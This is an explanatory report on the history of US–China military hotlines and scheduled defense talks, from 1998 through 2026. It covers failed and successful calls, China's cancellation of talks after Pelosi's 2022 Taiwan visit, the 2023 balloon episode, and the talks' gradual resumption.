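# The suspension and restoration of US–China military crisis channels, and what it implies for an AI channel

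## The telephone links and talks, and how they were used from 1998 to 2022

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up telephone links and regular talks so that their leaders, defense officials and military commanders can discuss dangerous incidents. American and Chinese ships and aircraft operate close together in the South China Sea and around Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, and a collision or misread maneuver could grow into a wider clash. China cancelled or suspended much of this contact in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two presidents agreed to resume it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up another line, for warning each other of serious incidents involving artificial intelligence.

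Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures, meaning steps such as a notification, a meeting or a hotline that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. Either side can use a telephone link whenever trouble starts. A scheduled meeting gives officers time to go over past incidents, but it is little help on the day of a collision. Neither obliges the other side to answer, which has been most of the difficulty since 1998.

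### The telephone links

The first line connects the two presidents. It grew out of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles near the island and the United States sent two naval battle groups. Recalling the crisis, Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific at the time, later told a Chinese naval officer, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a report for the US Congress. President Bill Clinton announced the line during President Jiang Zemin's visit in 1997 and said it would let them confer "at a moment's notice" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Government Publishing Office). The Chinese Foreign Ministry dates the signing of the agreement to a visit by the US secretary of state between April 29 and May 1, 1998, and the first call to May 25. That call lasted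 40 minutes and dealt with South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China*.

A line between the defense ministries took far longer. US officials formally proposed one in February 2004, but according to Kan, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gave no encouraging sign until June 2007. The PLA answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and progress seems to have required the attention of top leaders. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reports that President George W. Bush raised the matter directly with President Hu Jintao that September. In November, China's defense minister announced an agreement in principle at a press conference with US Defense Secretary Robert Gates, according to a transcript kept by the USC US-China Institute. Officials concluded the formal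 agreement in Shanghai in February 2008.

The result was the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), an encrypted line on which the two sides request and arrange calls. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) reports that Gates tried it out in April 2008 with a brief call congratulating the new Chinese minister, Liang Guanglie, on his promotion. The first working call came that May, when the US Pacific commander spoke to a deputy chief of the PLA's General Staff about two American transport planes carrying earthquake relief to Sichuan. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the two governments added video in 2015 and opened a separate hotline on cybercrime in 2016.

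### The scheduled talks

The oldest of the meetings are those held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), where officers from both sides discuss safety at sea and in the air. The two defense ministers signed the agreement in Beijing on January 19, 1998. "The World and Japan" Database has the full text, under the title *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998).

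Its nine articles provide only for meetings: an annual one of two or three days led by an admiral or general from each side, working groups of specialists, and special meetings if both sides want them. The delegations must agree on the agenda. A side that cannot take part must notify the other in writing, and either may leave the agreement on three months' notice. The text contains no procedure for a crisis. Kan described it as an arrangement "to talk about talking". Progress was slow, and the first joint search-and-rescue exercise under the agreement took place in 2006, after eight years of discussion.

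An impasse in the MMCA led to the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), which began in Washington in December 2006. In these talks, defense officials at about the level of a US deputy assistant secretary discuss policy disputes and plan other military contacts. When the fifteenth round met in Beijing in January 2020, the US Department of Defense (which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) sent its deputy assistant secretary for China, and the PLA sent the deputy director of its Office for International Military Cooperation.

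The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, the newest of the meetings, covers how the two militaries should reach each other in an emergency. It first met on October 28–29, 2020, when the DTL had been in place for twelve years, and discussed what each side means by crisis communication, prevention and management. The participants agreed that they needed "mechanisms for timely communication during a crisis", according to a Pentagon statement quoted in Republic World (2020).

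Theater commanders' talks are harder to classify. They are calls or meetings between the US Indo-Pacific commander, based in Hawaii, and the Chinese commanders responsible for the same region, such as the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. They have no dedicated line, so staff have to arrange each conversation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes Chinese hotlines at theater level as "aspirational and without precedent".

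### How a DTL call comes about

Nobody simply dials the DTL. A crisis notification annex sets out the procedure. It belongs to a 2014 memorandum in which the two ministries undertook to tell each other about major military activities, and the USC US-China Institute has published the text. General Mark Milley, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was the most senior US officer, described the American end of the process to the Senate. Together the two documents give this sequence:

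1. The caller's staff write a proposal. It should give the names of both speakers, the reason for the call, the type of line, and a preferred time with an alternative. Milley's staff first cleared the aims of a call with the defense secretary's China office.
2. The US defense attaché's office in Beijing passes the request to the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation. "I have no other means of communicating with the PLA," wrote Milley, in *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. Coordinating a call took "days if not weeks".
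3. The side that receives the request should answer yes or no, in writing, within 24 hours. If the two sides cannot settle on a time, either may put forward a more junior or alternate speaker.
4. The two speakers connect over the encrypted line. On Milley's video calls only the two generals appeared on screen, with staff present at both ends.

Under the annex, the side that wants a call should give 48 hours' notice, a norm the annex traces to the 2008 agreement. The other side has 24 hours to reply, and both should try to complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal. During a crisis, the caller may skip the notice period. News reports often cite 48 hours too, but with a different meaning. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon*, for example, reported that the 2008 agreement gives the other side "48 hours and up to respond", though nothing in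 the agreement prevents officials from talking at once.

The annex binds the two sides to very little. It operates on a "voluntary basis", and nearly every provision uses the word "should". A side that refuses a call in writing within 24 hours has fully complied. In a crisis, the caller does not have to give notice, but the deadline for a reply is no shorter, and the annex only suggests that another officer might step in if the one requested is unavailable. The closest it comes to accountability is an annual review, in which officials should discuss what happened to every call that either side proposed. That review takes place under the DPCT, so it would stop if the DPCT did.

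### Calls that failed and calls that got through

The presidential line was a year old when NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days, according to Freeman and McFarland.

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The American crew made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island, where the PLA held all 24 of them for 11 days. Prueher, the admiral who had once wished for a telephone number, was by then the US ambassador in Beijing. Neither the Foreign Ministry nor the PLA answered or returned his calls in the first hours. Freeman and McFarland put the wait at 12 hours. *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum 2022) puts it at 24 and quotes an embassy official who called it "the day of phone calls not returned".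 It also reports that the presidential line went unused. The DTL did not exist for another seven years, so the collision cannot count as a failure of that link. It does show that American calls were already going unanswered before the DTL existed, even though the officials had working telephones and knew whom to call.

The DTL changed the pattern less than its American sponsors had hoped. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, in the South China Sea. Gates told reporters that he had not used the hotline, but others evidently did try to call. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, in the Fortune report. Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the DTL for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff would pick up test calls and accept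 holiday greetings. If the matter was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen."

In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said that the PLA had agreed only that May to use the link, so the earthquake call of 2008 must have been an exception. The Obama administration began to use the DTL for routine conversations, and Kan lists three calls between senior defense leaders from March to May 2013. Routine use made the line more familiar to both sides, but also more like the scheduled talks, with staff planning calls well ahead.

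The next incident at sea did not follow that routine. In 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The crew acknowledged US radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them. Morris and Marcrum believe the DTL went unused, as do Freeman and McFarland, though neither pair is certain. Neither reports whether the Pentagon asked for a call, so it is safer to say that the line went unused than that China refused a call.

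The best-documented success came in the autumn of 2020. US intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, perhaps one that President Donald Trump would stage before the November election. Defense Secretary Mark Esper told Milley on October 22 to contact his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. The Joint Staff took the request to the attaché's office in Beijing on October 26, and the generals spoke by video on October 30, with eight people sitting in on the American side. In his opening statement to the Senate, printed in Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021), Milley described his message as "We are not going to attack you."

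A second call followed on January 8, 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, with eleven people listening in. The PLA had requested it on December 31, before the riot, and offered a choice of January 8 or 15. Milley's timeline shows that on December 22 US officials were also working to set up a new call, which the opening statement to the Senate left out. It also shows that Milley's staff asked on November 3 for a call on November 18. Trump dismissed Esper on November 9, between those dates. No November 18 call appears among the four that Milley held with Li between December 2019 and January 2021, and Milley gave no reason for the gap.

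These calls show that the DTL can carry a serious message when both sides want to talk. Freeman and McFarland think the Chinese side welcomed the October call because it saw American military action as a real and near possibility. They give part of the credit to unofficial meetings between retired officers and scholars, through which the Pentagon had learned of the Chinese fears. But even though those fears had built up over months, the call took eight days from Esper's order, which would be far too slow after a collision between two aircraft. It is also unclear how much the calls achieved, since reports that the PLA was lowering its readiness arrived on January 30, after Trump had left office.

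### Cutting contact before 2022

Both governments had broken off military contact long before August 2022, and the United States did so first. It suspended contacts and arms sales after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and did not resume exchanges until 1993. After the EP-3 collision, the Pentagon drew up a memo outlining another suspension. The White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld settled for approving contacts case by case and ruling out visits by US ships and aircraft. High-level defense talks resumed in late 2002, but Rumsfeld did not visit China until October 2005.

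China suspended military contacts after the Belgrade bombing in 1999. It did so again in October 2008 and January 2010, both times after the US president notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan. Kan quotes the Pentagon's complaint about the "continued politicization" of military ties. The 2008 suspension came only eight months after the DTL agreement. In 2007, while the link was still under discussion, a commentator at the Hudson Institute had argued that a dispute over Taiwan could easily freeze military relations whether or not a hotline existed.

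The break in the MMCA in December 2020 took a different form and may have had a different cause. The two sides had agreed to hold that year's meeting by video from December 14 to 16, but the PLA did not take part. The American account, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a ‘No-Show’ for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020), quotes its commander, Admiral Phil Davidson, as saying, "China does not honor its agreements." Davidson also called on the PLA to treat the MMCA as "an operational safety dialogue", which suggests a dispute over the agenda. The two sides had disagreed about the agenda before, in 2008, when US officers opposed a PLA proposal to bring policy differences into the meetings. Under the agreement's text in "The World and Japan" Database, a side that cannot attend must notify the other in writing, and both must consent to the agenda. Whether the PLA broke the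 agreement therefore depends on what it told the Americans beforehand, which Davidson's command did not disclose.

Two weeks after missing this meeting, the PLA asked for the January call with Milley. Contact could evidently fail at one level while continuing at another, and this happened again in 2021. The new US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesperson replied that Washington should not talk of hotlines while it built up its forces in the region. The DPCT still met that September, for the last time before the cancellations of August 2022.

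## China cancels the talks, August 2022 to November 2023

The two militaries already had little contact when Nancy Pelosi planned her trip to Taiwan. They had held 41 exchanges in 2014 but fewer than 20 a year during Trump's first term, according to the Carnegie Endowment. By August 2021 US and Chinese defense officials had not met to discuss crisis management for more than nine months, so the last such meeting was probably the first session of the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Austin did not speak to China's defense minister, General Wei Fenghe, until April 2022, more than a year into the job. By then US officials saw the lack of contact as increasingly dangerous, partly because they feared China might give Russia military support in Ukraine, according to WSLS's *US Pentagon chief speaks for 1st time to Chinese counterpart* (2022).

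### From the visit to the eight measures

Pelosi first planned to go in April 2022 but postponed the trip when she caught COVID-19, so both governments had months to anticipate it. On July 28, only days before the visit, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping spoke by telephone. *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) draws on later interviews with more than a dozen American policymakers and analysts and a similar number of Chinese ones, who disagreed about what the call had meant. Some of the Chinese believed the leaders must have agreed that Pelosi would stay away, since otherwise the call would not have happened. Some of the Americans thought Biden had made clear to Xi that he would do nothing to stop the trip.

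Pelosi was in Taiwan on August 2 and 3, the most senior American politician to visit since Speaker Newt Gingrich in 1997. The PLA began large exercises around the island on August 4 and fired missiles over it. The same day, Washington announced that it was postponing a scheduled test of an intercontinental missile as a sign of restraint. The Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that they had not recognized the postponement as a message until much later.

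On August 5 China announced eight countermeasures, listed in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures in Response to Nancy Pelosi's* (2022). Three begin with "canceling" and cover the theater commanders' talks, the DPCT and the MMCA meetings. The other five begin with "suspending" and cover civilian matters: the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, counternarcotics and climate change. The ministry did not explain why it used two different verbs or say what would lead it to resume any of the eight activities.

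The list did not include the DTL or the MMCA itself. China cancelled the meetings held under the MMCA but did not announce that it would leave the agreement. Several other arrangements also stayed in force, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. The table shows how active each military channel was at the time.

| Channel | On the August 5 list? | How it stood in August 2022 |
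|---|---|---|
| Theater commanders' talks | Yes | The US commander had been asking for a call since about spring 2021, without success |
| DPCT | Yes | Last met in September 2021 |
| MMCA meetings | Yes | Resumed in 2021 after the PLA's absence in 2020 |
| DTL | No | In force |
| 2014 understandings on notifying major activities and on safe conduct at sea and in the air | No | In force |
| 2017 framework for talks between the joint staffs | No | In force |

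The theater commanders' talks had stopped well before China cancelled them in August 2022. Admiral John Aquilino, who led US Indo-Pacific Command, said in October 2023 that he had been asking to speak to the PLA's eastern and southern commanders for "going on two and a half years", and none had accepted.

Formally, China cancelled routine meetings but kept the emergency links. In *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan* (Xue, 2022), Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, described the cancelled talks as lower-level and "generally more scripted", and said they were better for building understanding over time than for handling an emergency. John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, stressed that senior officers could still talk if they needed to (Defense One, 2022).

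In practice, the emergency links were of little use that week. Politico, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported on August 5 that senior Chinese officers had not returned calls from Austin and General Milley. The Chinese Defense Ministry's response neither confirmed nor denied this, according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'justified' in cancelling defence talks with US*. Freeman and McFarland likewise write that neither man could reach his counterpart. It is unclear how many calls the Pentagon made, or whether it proposed them in writing as the DTL procedure requires.

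### The balloon and the refused call

Relations improved a little that autumn. Biden and Xi met in November 2022 and announced that their governments would resume some of the dialogues that China had shut down. Austin met Wei in Cambodia the same month. Then, on December 21, a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of the nose of a US RC-135 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. Austin asked to talk to his counterpart but was again unable to, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

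A month later, on January 28, 2023, US officials detected a Chinese balloon near the Aleutian Islands. It crossed Alaska and Canada, then re-entered US airspace over Idaho. Biden authorized the military to shoot it down on February 1, but commanders waited until it was over water so that debris would not hit anyone. On February 4 an F-22 fighter destroyed it with a single missile about six miles off South Carolina. Chinese officials said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. A US official called that false and said the balloon had been trying to monitor military sites (Garamone 2023, *F-22 Safely Shoots Down Chinese Spy Balloon Off South Carolina Coast*).

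Within hours of the shootdown, Austin asked for a call with Wei over the DTL, and Wei declined. The Pentagon's press secretary, Brigadier General Patrick Ryder, announced the refusal on February 7 and said that lines between the militaries were "particularly important in moments like this". The Chinese Defense Ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, confirmed it two days later, saying that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and so "failed to establish the required atmosphere for dialogue and exchanges" (Jiang 2023, *China rejects US' phone call proposal*). Tan added that China reserved the right to use "necessary means" in similar situations.

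The balloon case is better documented than the calls of August 2022, because both governments agree that Austin asked for a call and Wei refused. The refusal did not break a firm commitment. The request came too late to affect the shootdown, though a conversation might have limited what followed.

China still communicated with the United States through diplomats. On February 7 its chargé d'affaires in Washington, the senior diplomat at the embassy, protested to officials at the State Department and the White House. China was insisting that the balloon was civilian, and a call between defense ministers would have undercut that claim. The United States also withheld contact to show displeasure that week, calling off a visit to China by Secretary of State Antony Blinken that Fortune described as meant to build the relationship.

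### The refused meeting in Singapore

Austin tried again in the spring of 2023. Wei's successor, General Li Shangfu, was due to attend the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defense forum in Singapore, on June 2–4. Several weeks beforehand, the Pentagon proposed that the two men meet there, and in late May it said China had declined.

Li had been under US sanctions since 2018 over the purchase of Russian fighter jets and air-defense missiles. The Biden administration said the sanctions did not prevent its officials from meeting him in Singapore. When a reporter asked whether the sanctions were the reason for China's refusal, Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, did not answer directly. She said Washington should "correct its mistaken actions" and create the conditions for a conversation, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says US must 'correct its mistaken actions'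 before top defence chiefs*.

The Chinese Defense Ministry later gave a fuller list of obstacles: US arms sales to Taiwan, reconnaissance flights close to China, and the sanctions on its minister. It also said that military communication "has not stopped" and confirmed that the PLA had attended a US-hosted defense meeting in Fiji, according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells out 'obstacles' to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* states that the PLA had "largely denied, cancelled, and ignored" American requests. The two accounts are compatible because the Chinese ministry was counting any contact at all, while the Pentagon was counting the contacts it had requested.

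The three cancelled talks resumed only after the two presidents agreed in November 2023 to restart them. China had already removed Li as defense minister in late October, so nobody found out whether lifting the sanctions would have led to a meeting.

### The argument over blame

China argued that Washington had caused the crisis and then asked for help managing it. Senior Colonel Wu Qian of the Defense Ministry said on August 8, 2022, that the US side had helped Pelosi's visit go ahead despite Chinese protests and bore "full responsibility" for the tension. "Communication needs sincerity," he added (Jiang, 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*). Chinese officials also rejected Gingrich's trip as a precedent, saying that one mistake does not justify another.

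The White House replied that the trip was consistent with longstanding policy and no reason for a crisis (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and NSC Coordinator for Strategic*, 2022). Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, called the crisis "essentially a manufactured one by Beijing", according to Taiwan News.

Much of this dispute was about whether Biden could have stopped Pelosi. He had no power to forbid the trip, because Congress is a separate branch of government, and many of the Americans whom Scobell and colleagues interviewed thought Chinese leaders had not understood this. But Biden could have tried to persuade her. Several of the American interviewees thought he had decided against it because Pelosi was unlikely to listen and he needed her help to pass laws. Some Chinese interviewees said that the administration later worked in private to keep the next Speaker,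 Kevin McCarthy, from going to Taiwan. If so, it had more influence than it admitted in 2022, though that would not show that it had wanted Pelosi to go.

The US government also gave a reason for keeping the channels open that did not depend on who was to blame. The Washington Times (2022) reported Kirby as saying that, with so many ships and aircraft in a confined area, it was "good, especially now, to have those lines of communication open". A pilot's misjudgment is equally dangerous whichever government started the dispute. Chinese officials did not accept that safety could be separated from politics. According to Freeman and McFarland, they see crisis lines as a distraction from the "root cause" of instability, which is Washington's refusal to respect what China calls its core interests. Neither government has been entirely consistent. The United States itself suspended military contacts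 after 1989, and China took Milley's call in 2020 without any settlement over Taiwan.

### Why China stayed silent

Many American specialists think Chinese leaders distrust hotlines because hotlines make it safer for US forces to operate near China. If a phone call can contain an accident, the Pentagon has less reason to keep its aircraft away. Freeman and McFarland call this "seatbelts for speeders", after the idea that drivers who feel protected take more risks. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023), Michael Green, who advised two US presidents on Asia, said of the Chinese military, "They want us to be anxious and nervous."

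This explanation fits China's objections to reconnaissance flights. It fits the balloon incident less well, because the intruding craft was Chinese and no US patrol would have become safer. The evidence for the explanation is mostly second-hand, from American experts and unnamed people said to be close to the Chinese government. The closest thing to an official statement of it is Wu's complaint that the United States creates crises in the name of managing them.

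Others think China used silence as a bargaining tool. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for the region, told senators in February 2023 that China opened and closed channels to signal pleasure or displeasure. Shattuck (2026), in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, calls the eight measures a case of "linkage", in which a government makes progress on one issue depend on another. He notes that they hit issues Biden cared about, including climate talks and action against fentanyl. The best support for this view is that the Chinese government named the changes it wanted before high-level talks could resume.

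China's stated reasons for refusing talks kept changing. In November 2024, a later Chinese defense minister declined to meet Austin, citing arms sales to Taiwan. Military Times' *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024) reported that a senior US defense official doubted this was the real reason and recalled the earlier ones, which were the sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit. The changes may mean that the reasons were pretexts, but a government with several real grievances would also cite different ones at different times.

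It is less clear what China gained. Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that the military exercises, not the cancelled talks, had kept McCarthy away from Taiwan. They saw the cancellations more as a statement of the principle that China would not cooperate in some areas while the United States challenged it over Taiwan.

A third account attributes the silence to how the Chinese system makes decisions. Freeman and McFarland argue that officers who spoke to a foreign government on their own could be accused of foreign influence, so everyone waits until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Victor Cha, a Korea specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubts that the silence is a tactic and says that nobody wants to "take bad news up to the top".

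This would explain the unanswered calls after a sudden accident such as the EP-3 collision. It explains August 2022 less well, since the American interviewees believed that Beijing had been preparing its response since April. It cannot explain the refusals of 2023, for which spokespeople gave public reasons, or fifteen months of cancelled meetings, because by then the leadership had decided. The bargaining account has the most direct evidence for those refusals, though distrust of hotlines would have made the decision easier.

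Chinese scholars put more weight on the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal militarily, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. If they are right, China might become more willing to use crisis channels as its military grows stronger, although the PLA became much stronger between 2001 and 2023 without China becoming obviously more willing to use them.

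### Whether the freeze raised the danger

The main evidence is a set of figures the Pentagon released on October 17, 2023. Ratner said Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of US aircraft since the fall of 2021, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300 (U.S. Department of Defense, *Sabrina Singh, Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary, Holds a Press Briefing With Assistant*, 2023).

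The rise therefore began almost a year before China cancelled any talks, so the freeze cannot have started it. The DPCT met in September 2021, and the MMCA meetings had resumed that year. The figures do not show whether the freeze made the rise worse, because the Pentagon gave one total for two years, with no breakdown by month.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos of Coercive and Risky PLA* (2023) describes 15 incidents in detail. Five took place between January and June 2022 and ten between December 2022 and September 2023. These counts don't establish that incidents increased, because the second period is longer and the Pentagon chose which cases to publish. One of the closest approaches happened before the freeze, on May 24, 2022, when a Chinese fighter over the East China Sea came within 15 feet to the side of a US plane and 10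 feet below it.

The category is loose. The Pentagon had usually called dangerous flying "unsafe" or "unprofessional", and reporters at the briefing asked how many of the 180 cases met that standard. Ratner said the detailed criteria were classified, and Aquilino said only that "a subset" met it. Aquilino also said that intercepts happen every day around the world and that the vast majority are safe. Neither man gave the number of US flights or of Chinese intercepts in the region. Without those numbers, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much of any increase came from Chinese pilots taking more risks on each flight and how much came from the two sides meeting more often.

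The Pentagon's own explanation also makes it unlikely that the freeze caused the intercepts. Ratner quoted its forthcoming report to Congress, which described them as "a centralized and concerted campaign" to make the United States and its allies change their operations. If that is right, the pilots were following a policy, and a yearly safety meeting would not have stopped them. The same applies at sea. ASPI's *China's unsafe behaviour against the US* describes how a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one on June 3, 2023, during the Singapore forum at which Li would not meet Austin. A meeting between the two ministers might have let Austin complain about it that weekend, but it would hardly have changed the destroyer's orders.

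The freeze could still have mattered after an accident, when commanders would have needed to find out quickly whether the other side had acted deliberately. None of the 15 published incidents ended in a collision, so the two militaries never had to handle one during those fifteen months.

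## The talks resume, November 2023 to December 2026

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, 467 days after China announced its eight countermeasures. They agreed to restart all three military talks that China had cancelled, as well as contact between senior defense leaders. They also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

### Two versions of the agreement

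The leaders "welcomed the resumption" of high-level military communication, the DPCT and the MMCA meetings, and both sides "are also resuming" telephone conversations between theater commanders, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The Chinese Defense Ministry confirmed the same four items two weeks later, Choi reports in *China confirms it is working with US to restore military communication channels*. The ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, said they would resume "on the basis of equality and respect", a phrase that does not appear in the American readout.

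That phrase made it easy for China to justify stopping again, since it could call almost any American action disrespectful. The American version also reads as if contact had already restarted, while Wu said the two defense ministries were still working out how to restart it. Neither gave a date. Wu spoke of "conducting" calls between theater commanders, while the White House used "resuming". "Conducting" fits the facts better, because Admiral Aquilino had asked for such a call for two and a half years without getting one, but a single translated word is weak evidence of what either side meant.

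Both governments left out the DTL, which China had never formally suspended, and the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Neither promised to answer the phone in an emergency. The day after the summit, Isaac Kardon, a specialist on the Chinese military, wrote in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) that none of the channels was new and that expecting the PLA to answer in a crisis was "a heroic assumption, given past practice".

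### Why China agreed

By November 2023, the two governments had been repairing relations for six months. In May, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, began a series of long private meetings with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Blinken made his postponed trip to Beijing in June, and other members of Biden's cabinet followed that summer. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy (2026), this sustained diplomacy restored strategic communication and military contacts.

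The summit gave Xi a reason to resume the talks. In the commentary with Kardon, the economist Yukon Huang wrote that Xi saw the meeting partly as a chance to improve his standing at home, which a disappointing economic recovery had weakened. Kardon thought China had followed its usual practice of withholding military contact to show displeasure, then offering to restore it as a "concession" in exchange for something else.

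China resumed the talks without any public US concession on its complaints about arms sales to Taiwan and reconnaissance flights. At Woodside, Biden told Xi that US policy on Taiwan had not changed and reaffirmed the American commitment to freedom of navigation and overflight. China may have received a private concession, or it may have valued a successful summit more than the leverage it gave up.

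The dispute over US sanctions on Defense Minister Li Shangfu was moot by the day of the summit, because China had removed him and not yet named a successor. In late December, after leaving the post empty for two months, it appointed Admiral Dong Jun, who was not under US sanctions. The vacancy made it easier for China to promise high-level contact without appearing to back down. But it can't explain the return of the DPCT or the MMCA meetings, because the defense minister attends neither.

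### The channels return one at a time

It took ten months for all the promised contacts to take place.

| Channel | First contact after Woodside | Time since the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint chiefs | Video call, December 2023 | About 1 month |
| DPCT | Meeting in Washington, January 2024 | About 2 months |
| MMCA | Two-day meeting in Hawaii, April 2024 | Nearly 5 months |
| Defense ministers | Video call, April 2024; meeting in Singapore, May 31, 2024 | 5 months; 6½ months |
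| Theater commanders | Video call, September 2024 | About 10 months |

Some of the delay had ordinary causes. Dong was new to his job, and MMCA delegations have to agree on an agenda before they meet. But officials arranged the DPCT, a formal round of talks between two delegations, in about two months. A single call between two commanders took five times as long to arrange, which suggests the PLA was reluctant to hold it. Aquilino handed over his command in May 2024 without ever having had such a call.

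His successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, spoke by video that September to General Wu Yanan, head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which is responsible for the South China Sea. The call came more than two years after China cancelled the theater commanders' talks. The Standard's *US warns of dangerous moves in PLA talk* reports that Paparo raised "unsafe interactions with US allies" and urged the PLA to reconsider tactics that could lead to escalation.

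Aquilino had also asked to speak to the Eastern Theater commander, whose area includes Taiwan, but that contact took even longer. Paparo met the current commander, General Yang Zhibin, on August 31, 2026, at a conference of defense chiefs in Victoria, Canada, according to a photo caption from U.S. Pacific Command (2026), as Paparo's headquarters is now called. The command described it as their first meeting in person, so they may have spoken by phone before. A Taiwanese commentary, yam News' *東海、台海、南海緊張升溫 陸方改變態度將盡快簽署兩軍危機溝通與預防備忘錄* (2026), calls it the first direct contact between theater commanders in two years. If that is right, the theater commanders' channel, which was the slowest to return, then went unused for most of the time since.

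The dangerous flying ended before the MMCA safety meetings resumed. Defense News reported in November 2024 that it had taken the Woodside summit for the risky Chinese intercepts to stop and the talks to resume. Officers did not hold their first MMCA meeting until almost five months after the summit, so that meeting can hardly have stopped the intercepts. An order from Chinese leaders is the more likely cause, and would fit the Pentagon's earlier claim that the intercepts were a centrally directed campaign.

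This makes it hard to judge how much the restored talks achieved. The Carnegie Endowment's history lists "improved crisis management" among the gains from Biden's diplomacy. Kardon expected the talks to reduce the risk only slightly, because they might keep an accident from escalating but could do nothing about deliberate confrontation. According to Defense News, American officials conceded that the talks accomplish little but insisted that two such powerful militaries should speak regularly. The calmer skies after Woodside are consistent with all three views. Only a collision or similar emergency would have shown whether the two sides had become better at handling one.

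### The refusal in Laos

China next refused a meeting in November 2024, a year after the summit. Austin and Dong were both due at a gathering of Asian defense officials in Vientiane, Laos, but Dong declined the Pentagon's offer to meet, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. It was the first time in a year that China had paused high-level military talks.

A senior US defense official doubted that Dong had turned down the meeting because of arms sales to Taiwan, but the sales were recent. In late October, Washington had announced deals for air defense systems and radars that could total almost $2 billion, and China had suspended military contacts over such sales in 2008 and 2010. However, the United States had also sent Taiwan large amounts of military aid earlier in 2024, and the talks had continued. Dong also had little to lose by refusing to meet Austin, who had only two months left in office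 after Trump's election victory in November.

The refusal was much narrower than the cancellations of 2022. Xi met Biden the same week in Peru, where Biden said that military leaders were talking regularly "at multiple levels". The defense official could not say whether a wider pause would follow, but none did. Officers met for MMCA talks in Shanghai the following April, when the two countries were raising tariffs on each other almost daily. The Pentagon may also have lost little by missing a meeting with Dong. Defense News describes the post of Chinese defense minister as largely ceremonial, and Dong was the third person to hold it in three years.

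### Contacts under Trump, 2025 and 2026

Trump's return to office in January 2025 put much of this in doubt. *Don't Blink*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, noted early in the new term that the administration still had posts to fill and that officials on both sides would need time to get to know each other. It also cited the crisis management expert Michael Swaine, who observed that retired officials and scholars had agreed on many possible crisis mechanisms in unofficial talks, but the governments had put few into practice.

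Top-level contact resumed that autumn. The new US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke to Dong by video in September 2025 and met him in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, on October 31. They talked for about 75 minutes and agreed to maintain direct military channels, according to yam News. The Global Times (2025), a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that Hegseth called the talks "good and constructive" and posted a photograph showing Paparo beside him.

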